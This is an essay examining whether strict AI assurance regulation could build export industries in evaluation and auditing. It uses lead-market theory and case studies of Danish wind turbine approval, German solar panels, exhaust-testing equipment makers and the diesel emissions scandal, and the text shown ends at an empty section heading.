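# Could Strict AI Assurance Rules Create Exportable Evaluation and Auditing Industries?

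## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Companies and public institutes test models, audit the organisations that run them and issue certificates that buyers and regulators can use. Some governments and researchers argue that assurance could become an export industry, and that a country that regulates AI early and strictly has a good chance of building one. The idea comes from environmental policy, where supporters of strict rules point to Denmark, whose wind turbine makers led the world's exports by the early 2000s after years of state support.

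Few supporters spell out the whole argument. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) called the United Kingdom "a first mover in AI assurance", although the country had no general AI law requiring it. A meeting of ministers and experts in Canberra in May 2026 tied rules to trade more closely. According to the Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026), clear regulation, infrastructure and testing capacity could turn Australia into a supplier of safety services and "exportable assurance frameworks". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the environmental comparison explicit, writing that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". But these companies make a regulated product, electric cars, and their success does not imply that an industry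 inspecting such products would also succeed.

### The causal chain and where it can break

The argument is a chain of causes. A government passes a strict rule, and companies that must comply need somebody to assess their systems. Domestic firms do this work and improve with practice. Other countries then pass similar rules, and the experienced firms sell to customers there. Any step can fail while the others hold, so a country can have a strict rule and a busy assessment industry and still export nothing.

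The rule must first create paid work for assessors. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose the most direct design, in which governments would require companies to buy regulatory services from government-licensed private regulators. Hadfield (2025), in *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future*, recommends that Canada adopt competing licensed providers of this sort. Most laws are less direct. If a company is allowed to assess itself, the rule may create a lot of internal paperwork but little income for anyone else. Companies can also avoid the rule. In the model of Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI Regulation*, companies may comply with a new AI rule, evade it by exploiting differences between jurisdictions, or leave.

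Demand for AI assurance also has sources other than law. The British trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors require assurance evidence before they commit money and that insurers consider it when deciding coverage. If an assurance industry grows after a law passes, some of that growth might therefore have happened anyway.

A rule also does not guarantee that the firms that learn from it will be domestic. DSIT cites a study by British regulators in which more British buyers of assurance were looking to foreign legislation, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when seeking services. British auditors can therefore gain experience from foreign rules. Domestic firms also need skilled staff and access to the systems they assess, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists shortages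 of both.

The next step depends on other governments. Many multinational companies extended their compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to other regions, and many governments modelled their own laws on it. Charles Mok (2025) describes this "Brussels effect" in *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* and questions whether it still holds for AI.

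Even where two countries' rules look similar, a regulator in one may refuse to accept an assessor's report from the other. DSIT found that differences between countries' frameworks and terminology were restricting trade in assurance. One remedy is mutual recognition, in which countries agree to accept each other's assessments. *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends such agreements.

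### What assessors do

Assurance is the umbrella term. For example, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot in February 2025 that paired assurance providers with organisations deploying generative AI applications.

Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted evaluation in secure enclaves. These protected computing environments let outsiders test a model while limiting what either side reveals.

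An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports the result. The British Standards Institution sells audits of algorithms and datasets, and uses an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias consistently.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The EU AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, which the maker assesses itself. Other products need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments as a third party, independent of both developer and customer. The amount of work that goes to outside assessors depends on which procedure applies.

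Accreditation is formal confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial. UKAS, the British national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The UK government expects accreditation to help British firms reach foreign markets because it is based on global standards, but in September 2025 the government judged that the market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully.

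### Lead markets

In *Indicators for Lead Markets of Environmental Innovations*, the economists Beise and Rennings define a lead market as the first country to adopt an innovation design that most other countries later adopt. A lead market need not have invented the design. Japan was the first to adopt the fax machine, and the Nordic countries were the first to adopt the mobile phone. If a country's early choice doesn't spread, Beise and Rennings call the country an idiosyncratic market. France, for example, adopted Minitel, an online service, in the early 1980s, but the internet later displaced it. Firms in an idiosyncratic market do well at home for a time and then have to switch to the design that everyone else uses.

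Beise had earlier sorted the reasons why a design spreads into five advantages. A price advantage arises when the home design gets cheaper relative to foreign ones, often because a large or growing market lets producers spread their costs. In assurance, firms that had done many similar audits would charge less for the next one. A demand advantage arises when home customers meet a problem before customers elsewhere do. A country whose hospitals and banks adopted AI early would have this advantage. A transfer advantage arises when foreigners can see that the design works in the home country and so can copy it at less risk. An export advantage comes from similar conditions at home and abroad, and from firms with long experience of exporting. Audit criteria that follow the details of one country's employment law would lack it. A market-structure advantage comes from competition, because rival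 firms try out more designs than a monopolist does and so are more likely to find one that also suits foreigners.

Companies have too little reason to develop environmental products such as cleaner electricity unless policy intervenes, because much of the benefit goes to the public and very little to the buyer. Beise and Rennings therefore place strict regulation inside the market-structure advantage. Cleff and Rennings (2014), in *Are there any first and second mover advantages for eco-pioneers*, count it separately, as a sixth advantage. In both accounts, the pioneer bears extra costs and loses competitiveness in the long run unless other countries adopt similar policies. Innovations that pay for themselves, for instance by cutting an energy bill, are an exception, since foreigners may buy them without being required to by law.

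Beise-Zee and Rennings (2003), in *Lead Markets of Environmental Innovations*, applied the model to wind power and fuel-efficient cars, and found that strict regulation had created lead markets when a global trend in demand or regulation supported it. A failure in the car market illustrates this condition. In 1993 Volkswagen introduced the Golf Ecomatic, which switched its engine off at red lights and used 20 to 25 percent less fuel. The car won environmental awards, but Volkswagen sold only 3,000, partly because it felt strange to drive. A diesel Golf from about the same time, which saved fuel and had more power, sold very well.

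Two cases, both national successes, are thin support for a general rule. Cleff and Rennings describe the national evidence as anecdotal and say that no consistent theory of lead markets exists. In the lecture *Are there any first mover advantages for pioneering countries on environmental markets*, Rennings (2014) also asked whether the idea of a dominant design applies outside mass markets, and noted that the original model ignored the supply side. Both doubts matter for assurance. An audit is a service, often made to order, and its nearest equivalent to a dominant design is a shared standard or test method. The model is still useful because it directs attention to other countries' behaviour. Exports depend on foreign laws if companies buy audits only because a law obliges them to, but can grow without such laws if investors and insurers want audits anyway.

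### Gains for the regulated, flight from the rule, and late starters

The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules often improve a country's competitive position, a claim now called the Porter hypothesis. Its weak form is that well-designed strict regulation spurs innovation, and its strong form is that this innovation can more than repay the cost of complying. Rennings concluded from the research in 2014 that the positive effects on innovation and competitiveness are real but do not fully cover the costs, which leaves the strong form in doubt.

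Two theoretical models of AI regulation match different forms of the Porter hypothesis. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, then one company builds a general-purpose model and specialists adapt it to particular uses. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can backfire. A stronger standard that binds both the company and the specialists works as a commitment device and can leave all of them better off than they would be without regulation, much as the strong form predicts. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines raise investment in safety but reduce profits and might slow adoption, which fits only the weak form. Both results are deduced from assumptions, and the second model treats the companies that use AI as identical.

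Both results concern the companies under the rule. Assessors are affected differently because they earn the fees that developers pay for audits. An assessment industry can therefore grow in a country where the strong form of the Porter hypothesis is false. It could even grow because compliance is expensive, at least until its customers leave.

Economists call the environmental version of that last possibility the pollution haven effect, in which trade or production moves towards countries with laxer environmental rules. Jänicke and Jacob (2002), in *Ecological Modernisation and the Creation of Lead Markets*, describe a related contrast drawn by the political scientist David Vogel. Under the "Delaware effect", governments compete for business by lowering standards, as Delaware did with its company charter rules. Under the "California effect", a large market's strict standard raises standards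 elsewhere, as California's car rules did among manufacturers around the world.

The California effect can also create exports without other governments copying the rule. If a foreign developer hires an assessor in a large regulated market to gain access to it, the assessor earns export revenue. A small country has much less of this leverage because a developer can stay out of its market.

Waiting also has advantages. Cleff and Rennings write that a second mover can use the pioneer's investments for free, respond to changes in technology or customer needs that the pioneer overlooked, and leapfrog, meaning catch up in a few large steps. They cite Hilton's study of 48 countries that phased out lead from petrol. Early starters took about 15 years on average and late starters about 10, because the pioneers had already shown that the technology and the policy worked.

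The evidence on individual firms is mixed. In a study of 264 new industrial markets by Min, Kalwani and Robinson, pioneers of radically new products were more likely to fail than early followers, while pioneers of incremental products were less likely to. Auditing a company's AI management system looks incremental, since auditors have long certified management systems for quality and information security. Testing the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities has no such precedent, so pioneers there probably face a higher risk of failure.

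### Three industries and three outcomes

A rule can affect the makers of the regulated product, the makers of measuring equipment, and the firms that sell assessments. Official statistics can combine these groups. DSIT's count of British assurance suppliers, for instance, includes both 225 AI developers and 84 specialist assurance companies. Each industry can end up exporting, become a domestic compliance trade that serves only local customers, or suffer displacement, in which either the regulated activity or the industry that supports compliance moves abroad.

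| Industry | Example in AI | Exports | Domestic compliance trade | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated product | Hiring software, chatbots | Foreigners buy the product, partly because it met the strict rule | Makers adapt a version for the home market only | Developers move away or withdraw the product |
| Measuring equipment | Software that tests models for bias or dangerous abilities | Foreign testers buy the tools | Only local testers use the tools | Local testers import their tools |
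| Assessment service | Audits, certification | Foreign customers pay domestic assessors | Local companies are the only clients | Foreign assessors win the work, or it leaves with the developers |

Danish turbines belong in the top row, with the products, so they are at best indirect evidence about auditors. A country can also do well in one row and not the other. A developer might leave while the auditors it trained find clients abroad, or developers might stay and hire foreign auditors.

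Two measures help distinguish an export industry from a domestic compliance trade: export intensity, which is the share of an industry's revenue that comes from foreign customers, and the share of the home market that foreign suppliers hold. Total revenue is less useful because it grows in both cases after a strict rule. German solar power shows why the second measure is needed. Generous state support built a large home market, but most of the panels came from abroad.

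## Wind turbines in Denmark and solar panels in Germany

Denmark and Germany both paid people to install a new energy technology before most other countries did. Denmark ended up with the world's largest turbine maker, while Germany installed many solar panels but lost most of its panel manufacturers. The Danish case is also directly relevant to AI assurance because Denmark subsidized only turbines that a public test station had approved.

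### A subsidy with a test attached

Danish interest in wind power revived after the 1973 oil crisis, helped by strong public opposition to nuclear power. In 1978 the government set up a test station for small turbines at Risø, a nuclear research centre. A year later the government began to pay part of the price of a turbine, provided Risø had approved the type. The subsidy covered 30 percent of the investment in 1979 and 10 percent in 1988, and ended in 1989 (Sovacool and Sawin 2010, *Creating Technological Momentum*).

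DTU Wind Energy (2019), an anniversary book from the university department that grew out of the test station, dates the first approvals to August 1979. No turbine standards existed then, so the staff relied on ordinary engineering judgement. The factories had perhaps one or two engineers each, who could not use the researchers' advanced models, so in the early 1980s the station wrote a simple set of design rules, which it called a load paradigm. Its staff took 1930s measurements of how hard the wind presses on a turbine, both stationary and turning, applied what they knew about vibration, and added a large safety margin. Peter Hjuler Jensen, who ran the approval scheme in the 1980s, admits that some of this work was very rough. He thinks the first turbines were probably five to ten times stronger than they needed to be, but they lasted.

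The station learned most from breakdowns. Turbine owners had formed an association in May 1978, partly because so many of their machines were failing, and it collected production figures and fault reports. Operators also had to file annual performance reports in return for tax credits and subsidies. Some manufacturers wanted to keep their problems quiet, and for a while they argued with the owners over whether the station should publish its solutions to faults in individual makes. Politicians became involved, and the solutions were published, so manufacturers could use repairs the station had worked out for their competitors' turbines.

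The Danish station approved turbine designs and also helped manufacturers improve them, a double role that auditor independence rules usually forbid today. It could do both because the state paid most of its costs and because Danish officials wanted to build a wind industry as well as keep it safe.

Denmark kept its approval rule after the subsidy ended. No one may install a turbine in Denmark or Danish waters unless the turbine and its foundation have been approved, according to the International Energy Agency's policy summary *Technical certification scheme for the design, manufacture and installation of wind turbines*. Risø itself approved turbines until 1995 and remained responsible for the scheme until 2016, when the Danish Energy Agency took it over.

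### The boom in California

Denmark had only 24 wind turbines in 1979. American customers turned Danish turbine makers into exporters. Between 1981 and 1985, developers put up more than 95 percent of the world's new turbines in California, where federal and state tax credits each covered 25 percent of the capital cost. The state also measured the wind and published the results. After catching the power companies colluding to avoid an order to develop renewable energy, the state's utility regulator made them offer independent producers standard contracts at fixed prices.

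Gipe and Möllerström (2022), in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development*, count more than 4,600 Danish turbines among the nearly 11,000 that developers installed in California during the 1980s. Sales peaked in 1985, when European makers shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States, most of them Danish, according to Wind-Works' *European Experience*. Sovacool and Sawin put the Danish share of the world market that year at 50 percent, but California made up nearly all of that market. The Danish engineer Henrik Stiesdal told Maritime Reporter (2022) that California had about 85 percent of the world's installed wind capacity by 1985, and that Danish firms had supplied about half of it.

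The boom ended abruptly when the federal credit lapsed and California cut its own credit to 10 percent, and in 1986 the market collapsed. Most American manufacturers failed, as did many Danish ones. Gipe and Möllerström describe Bonus, which Stiesdal later joined, as one of the few to survive without a bankruptcy. The surviving Danish firms turned back to customers at home, where sales were growing steadily, and kept much of their position abroad.

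The later figures come from several sources. The U.S. International Trade Commission reported that Vestas, the largest Danish maker, had 13 percent of the American market in 2008, and Electricity Forum's *Denmark needs turbine test center* gives a world ranking for 2009. Because the table mixes sales, capacity and rank, it indicates Denmark's standing at each date but cannot show a precise trend.

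| Date | Position of Danish turbine makers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Half of the world market; about 700 of the 1,500 megawatts in California | Sovacool and Sawin |
| 1990 | 45 percent of the world's turbine capacity | Sovacool and Sawin |
| 2001, before mergers | Four of the six largest makers in the world | Sovacool and Sawin |
| 2008 | Vestas has 13 percent of the US market, General Electric 43 percent | U.S. International Trade Commission |
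| 2009 | Vestas is the largest maker; Chinese firms are third, fifth and seventh | Electricity Forum |
| 2017 | Vestas is still the largest; Goldwind of China is third | DTU Wind Energy |

### How much the approval rule explains

The best evidence for the rule is the reliability of the machines. In 1985, 98 percent of Danish turbines worked properly, compared with only 38 percent of American ones, according to figures cited in *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies* (Neij and Andersen, 2012). American makers had rushed to meet the boom without adequate testing, and Sovacool and Sawin list the lack of standards and certification among the causes of the lasting damage to the American industry. Stiesdal, who helped design the turbine that took Vestas into the business, says that system approval gave Danish firms a much stronger position in export markets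 than suppliers from countries without it. He said this in the department's own anniversary book, where praise is expected, but he spent his career in the companies and had no need to give the testers so much credit.

The timing of the key invention does not fit this view well. In the autumn of 1978 two turbines spun out of control and destroyed themselves. Both used blades from Økær, a small supplier whose founder, Erik Grove-Nielsen, then stopped production. By that winter he was delivering blades whose tips turned automatically to slow the rotor when it ran too fast. Gipe and Möllerström think this device may have been the most important single technical factor in the Danish success. Risø issued its first approvals in August 1979, so the manufacturers had dealt with their most dangerous fault before any rule required them to.

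Danish turbines also had advantages that did not come from regulation. Many of their makers came from farm machinery and built heavily. Relative to the area their rotors swept, Danish turbines contained about twice as much material as most American ones, whose designers often came from the aerospace industry. The Danes also bought ordinary gearboxes and generators that other industries already used in large numbers. Karnøe's *Technological innovation and industrial organization in the danish wind industry* starts from the paradox that a low-technology Danish industry with very little research funding achieved more than high-technology American companies with a lot of it. Between 1975 and 1988 the American government spent twenty times as much as the Danish government on wind research.

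The Netherlands offers a rough test of what the Danish station added. The Dutch government also had subsidies and a test station by 1981, and Økær sold its blades to both Dutch and Danish makers. But Dutch policy relied on competition, and manufacturers got no help improving their turbines. Neij and Andersen conclude that the Dutch missed much of the learning that took place in Denmark. The Dutch industry never became a comparable exporter. This suggests that the advice attached to Danish testing mattered more than simply having a test. But comparing two countries cannot settle much, since Denmark also had its owners' association and a longer tradition of building turbines.

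California's buyers did not need Danish approval either. The tax credits rewarded investment whether or not a turbine performed well, and an American company, US Windpower, had installed 2,700 turbines by the end of 1986, more than any other manufacturer, without such a scheme. The approval rule cannot have created the demand, but it probably helped Danish manufacturers keep their customers once people could see which turbines still worked, and later sell to more cautious buyers.

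None of these accounts estimates how much of the success was due to the rule. A reasonable reading is that public money in Denmark and California created the sales, early entry and workshop experience supplied a good basic design, and approval and testing made that design dependable sooner. *Historical trajectories and corporate competences in wind energy*, a history of the industry since the nineteenth century, also finds that policy mattered a great deal from the time of California's measures, and that Danish firms benefited more from those measures than American firms.

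Denmark's rule was not very strict at first, either. Manufacturers that sought approval got subsidised customers and free engineering advice. Rules that threaten fines and offer no help would give companies quite different reasons to cooperate with their assessors.

### Whether Denmark exported the testing too

Danish testers worked abroad. DTU Wind Energy says it measured and approved 247 Vestas turbines at Sky River, an American wind farm. Its materials laboratory gained accreditation for testing fibre composites in 1983 and could certify the materials in the thousands of blades that Danish firms sold to California. Since 1987 the department has marketed WAsP, a program for predicting the wind at a given site, and engineers around the world use it.

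But much of the foreign work was aid. Denmark helped fund a test station and training centre in India, and supported the department's wind measurements in South Africa. Denmark, the United Nations and the World Bank funded the work in Cape Verde. These projects spread Danish methods and no doubt helped Danish manufacturers, but a service funded by the exporting country's taxpayers is not evidence of a commercial market for it.

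Risø ran the approval scheme's secretariat under a domestic contract. Its report on that work describes handling daily administration, reviewing small turbines and drafting licensing rules, all for the Danish Energy Agency. Commercial certification of turbines for the world market went to international firms, most prominently DNV of Norway, which merged with its German rival Germanischer Lloyd in 2013. These firms do some of that work in Denmark but are owned elsewhere.

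Denmark had more influence on the standards themselves. In 1987 the head of the Risø test station, Jørgen Christensen, chaired the first international committee on wind turbine standards, and the Danish state paid for this work for many years. Danish rules became the basis of the European ones. Danish manufacturers gained an advantage because foreign rules grew out of requirements they already met. Denmark earned little directly from the standards, since anyone may test to a published standard.

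In 2019 the department had about 250 employees, who taught and did research as well as testing, while Vestas had 24,400. The whole Danish wind sector accounts for about 2.5 percent of the country's private-sector jobs, according to the UN climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC), and almost all of these are in making, designing and installing turbines. Denmark's export success was in turbines, the regulated product, and the testers mostly supported it.

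### Germany's panels

A 1990 law required German utilities to buy electricity from independent producers, on terms that mainly suited wind power. The Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 did the same for solar power at a far higher price. It gave owners of new solar installations a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for electricity sold to the grid, of about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years. A 2004 amendment raised the rate for small rooftop systems to about 57 cents, many times the wholesale price of electricity. The rate for new installations was to fall each year because panels were expected to become cheaper.

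The law succeeded in getting panels onto roofs. Germany had roughly 0.1 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2000, about 1 gigawatt in 2004, 18 in 2010 and more than 30 in 2012. For some years the law also looked like a success for industry. Germany made about a fifth of the world's solar cells in 2005, when China made less than a tenth, and in 2008 a German company, Q-Cells, was the world's largest cell maker. Rennings points out that the 2008 version of the act justified support for renewable energy partly with the claim that first-mover advantages "already pay off for Germany in its exports".

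The tariff, however, paid the same price for electricity no matter who had made the panel. Chinese firms such as Suntech, founded in 2001, built factories mainly to supply foreign customers, with Germany among the most important markets. China's home market was still tiny. By 2010 Chinese firms made almost half of the world's solar cells, while the German share had fallen below a tenth. In 2012 China's share was around 60 percent. Prices fell by well over half between 2008 and 2012, which helped buyers but was ruinous for manufacturers with higher costs. The Berlin company Solon filed for insolvency in December 2011, and Q-Cells followed in April 2012. The Korean group Hanwha bought Q-Cells. SolarWorld, the best-known remaining German maker, stayed solvent until 2017.

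German companies that sold production equipment did much better for a time. Centrotherm, Schmid, Roth & Rau and others supplied furnaces, coating machines and sometimes complete production lines, and most of their sales went abroad, mainly to Asia. The law that German politicians had expected to support panel makers thus also created work for German engineers who supplied Chinese factories. But these sales depended on customers expanding, so orders dried up when Chinese factories had more capacity than they could use. Centrotherm sought protection from creditors in July 2012. Chinese firms later learned to build most of the machines themselves.

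Germany also exported testing, the part of its solar industry most similar to AI assurance. To sell in Europe, panel makers needed certificates showing that their products met international standards for durability and safety. German testing organisations, notably TÜV Rheinland, issued many of these certificates to Chinese manufacturers and opened laboratories in China, so they could follow the factories when production moved. They kept this business because the buyers and lenders who wanted the certificates were still in Europe, and those buyers already knew the German testing organisations.

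Rennings classes German solar support as a kick-off policy, which starts a market without securing the lasting advantage that lead-market theory predicts. He attributes the shift to other countries' better climate and lower labour costs. Labour costs are probably not the main reason, since cell production was already highly automated. The size of the Chinese factories, a dense network of local suppliers and easy credit from state banks probably mattered more. Climate affects where people install panels more than where companies make them.

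### Why the two industries ended differently

California has more in common with Germany than Denmark does. Both California and Germany offered generous payments to anyone who installed the new technology, and foreign manufacturers took a large part of both markets. Danish firms did so in California, and Chinese firms later did so in Germany. Suppliers of any nationality can therefore win a large subsidised market if they can make a cheap and reliable product when the subsidies become available, and in the early 1980s those suppliers happened to be Danish.

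Transport costs, a common explanation for the different outcomes, cannot explain the Danish breakthrough, because the turbines of the 1980s were small and crossed the Atlantic in containers, as solar panels do now. They matter more today because modern towers and blades are expensive to move, which makes it hard for a distant factory to undercut a local one. Even so, high transport costs do not necessarily keep jobs in the pioneer's country. As the American market grew, foreign and domestic makers opened factories there. The U.S. International Trade Commission counted at least ten blade makers and fifteen tower makers with American plants open or planned, and employment in American turbine manufacturing reached about 20,000 in 2008. An exporting firm may do very well in such a market while its home country gains relatively few jobs.

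Know-how is a better explanation. A newcomer to solar could buy machines that incorporated much of the know-how it needed, and the supplier's engineers would install them. Turbine makers depended much more on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to write down. They had to learn how a particular gearbox behaves after five winters, and sharing information about faults among owners, testers and factories was an efficient way to do so in Denmark.

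Even so, companies could buy much of the know-how for making wind turbines. Vestas had bought its first successful design from a small machine shop. The Spanish firm Gamesa paid for the right to make Vestas turbines from 1994, and General Electric bought technology from Tacke, a German maker. Indian and Chinese firms also bought licences, though often for older and smaller models, and their machines performed poorly at first. A founder of Goldwind spent three months at Risø in about 1990, reading whatever the station had on wind power. Tacit knowledge gave the Danes a lead of perhaps fifteen or twenty years, which is fairly short for a country's industrial policy, though long for a company.

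Certification helped incumbents in both industries less than one might expect, because foreign companies could also earn the certificates that showed buyers a product was sound. A certificate from a respected German laboratory made it easier for an unknown Chinese solar panel brand to sell in Germany. In wind, India and China set up their own certification programmes in response to the poor performance of their turbines, which Neij and Andersen describe as part of the two countries' effort to catch up. A pioneer's approval scheme can thus become a model for its competitors.

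Rival governments' policies mattered in both cases but took different forms. China helped its solar manufacturers expand for export. In wind, it built a huge home market, reserved much of it for domestic products, and used duties and taxes to favour turbines made in China. *Historical trajectories and corporate competences in wind energy* links the later growth of German, Spanish and Chinese makers to domestic subsidies and local-content rules. Denmark had faced no such policies in the early 1980s, when the world's biggest market was open to any supplier and had weak domestic manufacturers.

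*A Policy Learning Perspective on Developing Sustainable Energy Technologies* (Gregersen and Johnson, 2009) reports that the Danish market for new turbines nearly disappeared after a change of government in 2001. Vestas was still the world's largest turbine maker in 2009. Home demand seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when firms needed somewhere to make their mistakes, and again after the Californian crash. An established company with customers in many countries could manage without it for some years.

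Denmark could not match the size of the Chinese market. China accounted for more than a third of the world's new wind capacity in 2009, and Chinese manufacturers have since taken the leading places in worldwide installations, largely through sales at home. European turbine makers have kept more of the market outside China than German solar makers did, but they have still lost enough market share to weaken any claim that an early approval rule gives permanent leadership.

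The Danish government responded to the Chinese challenge with more testing. In 2010 the prime minister argued that Denmark needed a new test centre for large turbines to stay ahead, and the centre opened at Østerild in 2012. Danish expertise still attracts foreign companies, including the rivals that learned from it. Goldwind set up a development office in Denmark in 2016, and by the time of the Risø anniversary it had 30 employees there, out of more than 8,000 worldwide.

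## Vehicle exhaust limits and the companies that measure them

Danish turbine testing stayed small compared with the industry it served. Limits on car exhaust gave rise to much larger exporters of measuring equipment. Horiba of Japan and AVL of Austria supply test equipment to car makers around the world, and both earn most of their income abroad. Exhaust limits also created a European market for vehicle approvals, which failed badly in the diesel scandal of 2015.

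### What a certification test measures

In the 1950s researchers in California traced the state's smog to carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) in car exhaust. Horiba's *HII*, a history of the company's American subsidiary by two of its executives, describes the test that California then introduced. A driver took the car through a set pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a machine whose rollers let a car drive in place. Analysers measured the concentration of each pollutant in the undiluted exhaust, and technicians usually calculated the averages by hand from paper charts.

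Concentration is a poor guide to total pollution, since a large engine puts out more gas than a small one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, therefore chose to measure mass. In its Federal Test Procedure the car follows a speed pattern based on commuting in Los Angeles. A constant volume sampler mixes the exhaust with filtered air so that the total flow stays the same however hard the engine works, and collects a small, proportional part of the mixture in a bag. The laboratory can then calculate the weight of each pollutant. In simplified form:

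emissions per mile = concentration in the bag × total volume of diluted exhaust × density of the pollutant ÷ miles driven

The procedure also specified how to analyse the gas in the bag, using infrared light for carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, a flame for hydrocarbons, and a light-emitting chemical reaction for nitrogen oxides.

This level of detail made it possible to sell the equipment abroad. German and Japanese manufacturers that wanted to sell cars in the United States had to test them by the American method, which gave them a strong reason to buy equipment whose results would match the EPA's. Japan and the European countries used different driving patterns and limits, but they adopted the same kind of sampler. A supplier could therefore sell much the same machine in many countries and adapt the software to local rules.

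### From breath analysers to car exhaust

Horiba developed its first exhaust analyser from an infrared medical instrument it had built to analyse human breath, after a Japanese government researcher asked for a system that could measure car exhaust. According to Horiba's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the annual filing that Japanese law requires, the company began selling exhaust analysers in November 1965. Japan set its first exhaust limit, on carbon monoxide, in 1966.

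Business at home was slow, so the founder, Masao Horiba, and a colleague took a portable analyser to the United States. They travelled between car makers by bus and stayed in YMCAs. Ford bought a demonstration model. In 1970 Horiba formed a joint venture in California with Olson, an established American supplier of emissions systems, and by 1973 the company owned the whole business. Horiba's most important purchase was the patent for a sampler designed by the American company Philco-Ford. The sampler used a critical flow venturi, a narrow nozzle that controls the flow more accurately than the pumps in earlier samplers. In 1975 Horiba delivered a system with the new sampler to the EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

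Regulators continued to buy from Horiba. In the early 1990s it won an international EPA tender to supply up to 20 dynamometers of a new design, which the EPA later required for all its certification tests. Horiba also supplied more than 450 systems for an EPA inspection programme in areas with heavy smog. Horiba executives wrote the history that this account draws on, so rival suppliers barely appear in it.

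Horiba claims on an undated product page that it has 80 percent of the world market for automotive emissions analysers. The company describes its published market shares as its own estimates in its annual report, Horiba (2025), so the figure is better evidence that it leads the market than of its exact share. Its revenue figures are more reliable. More than 70 percent of the group's sales in 2024 came from outside Japan. Its vehicle business, which also sells other test equipment and engineering services, brought in ¥85.4 billion, about 27 percent of group sales. The American subsidiary had sales of ¥79.2 billion in 2025 across all of Horiba's products, according to the statutory filing.

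AVL dates its origin to 1948, when Hans List set up an office to design engines, long before any country limited car exhaust. AVL (2026) reports that exports made up 97 percent of its €1.83 billion revenue in 2025. Revenue in 2024 was €2.03 billion (AVL (2025)). Both revenue figures are the company's own and include engine design and simulation software. AVL has 12,000 employees, 3,650 of them in Graz, its home city.

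Exhaust measurement is only modestly profitable for Horiba today. According to Horiba's *Financial Information* (2026), the division that includes vehicle testing earned ¥9.4 billion of the group's ¥53.0 billion operating profit in 2025, while semiconductors and materials earned ¥44.5 billion. Demand for engine testing was recovering because several countries had slowed their move to electric cars. Companies that measure a regulated product can lose their market when people stop buying that product.

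### Whose rules built these exporters

Japanese regulation explains part of Horiba's success. A Japanese official asked for its first exhaust-measuring system, and Japanese limits soon became strict. In 1978 Japan enforced a nitrogen oxide limit of 0.25 grams per kilometre, based on an American target that the United States had postponed. Japanese car makers needed good analysers to meet it. But Horiba had equipped the EPA by then, with the help of an American partner and an American patent.

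AVL fits the argument less well. Austria adopted American-style limits in the late 1980s, before the European Community did but more than a decade after the United States. Austrian customers now provide only about 3 percent of AVL's revenue. AVL's success abroad is probably due more to its knowledge of engines, which foreign manufacturers needed once their own governments set limits, than to Austrian rules.

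The United States doesn't fit the expectation that strict rules create national exporters. It wrote the most influential test procedure and bought much of the early equipment, yet a Japanese company, Horiba, became the leading supplier. The EPA invited foreign bids, and Horiba was willing to buy the technology it lacked. Americans did gain skilled jobs, since Horiba built its systems in Irvine, California, and wrote software in Ann Arbor, close to the EPA's laboratory and the Detroit car makers. Exhaust limits had a global trend behind them, like the one Beise-Zee and Rennings found in their lead markets. That trend created a world market for measurement but did not determine which country's companies would serve it.

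### How diesel cars passed the test

Accurate instruments did not prevent the worst failure of exhaust regulation, because the cars were programmed to run differently in the laboratory. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of violating American emissions standards, and the company then admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained a defeat device, software that turned on the full emissions controls only when it recognised a laboratory test. On the road, the cars produced far more nitrogen oxides than American law allowed.

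The fixed test procedure made the equipment easy to export, but it also made the test easy to recognise. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the European test of the time as a 20-minute run covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour, under controlled temperature and humidity. Manufacturers also exploited it without any illegal software, for example by adjusting brakes and tyres or disconnecting the alternator to lighten the load on the engine. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that official carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars fell by almost 31 percent between 2001 and 2016, while their emissions on the road fell by only 9 percent.

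In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that cars tested with portable analysers, which a car can carry while it drives, emitted significantly more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission began to develop a road test, but manufacturers still did not have to pass one in 2015. In the United States, the ICCT paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with a portable Horiba analyser. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. After the results came out in 2014, Californian and federal regulators questioned Volkswagen and ran further tests. The company offered other explanations for more than a year before it confessed.

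The problem went well beyond one company. When authorities in several European countries retested diesel cars, almost all the recent models emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed, some more than ten times as much.

### Approval authorities with customers to keep

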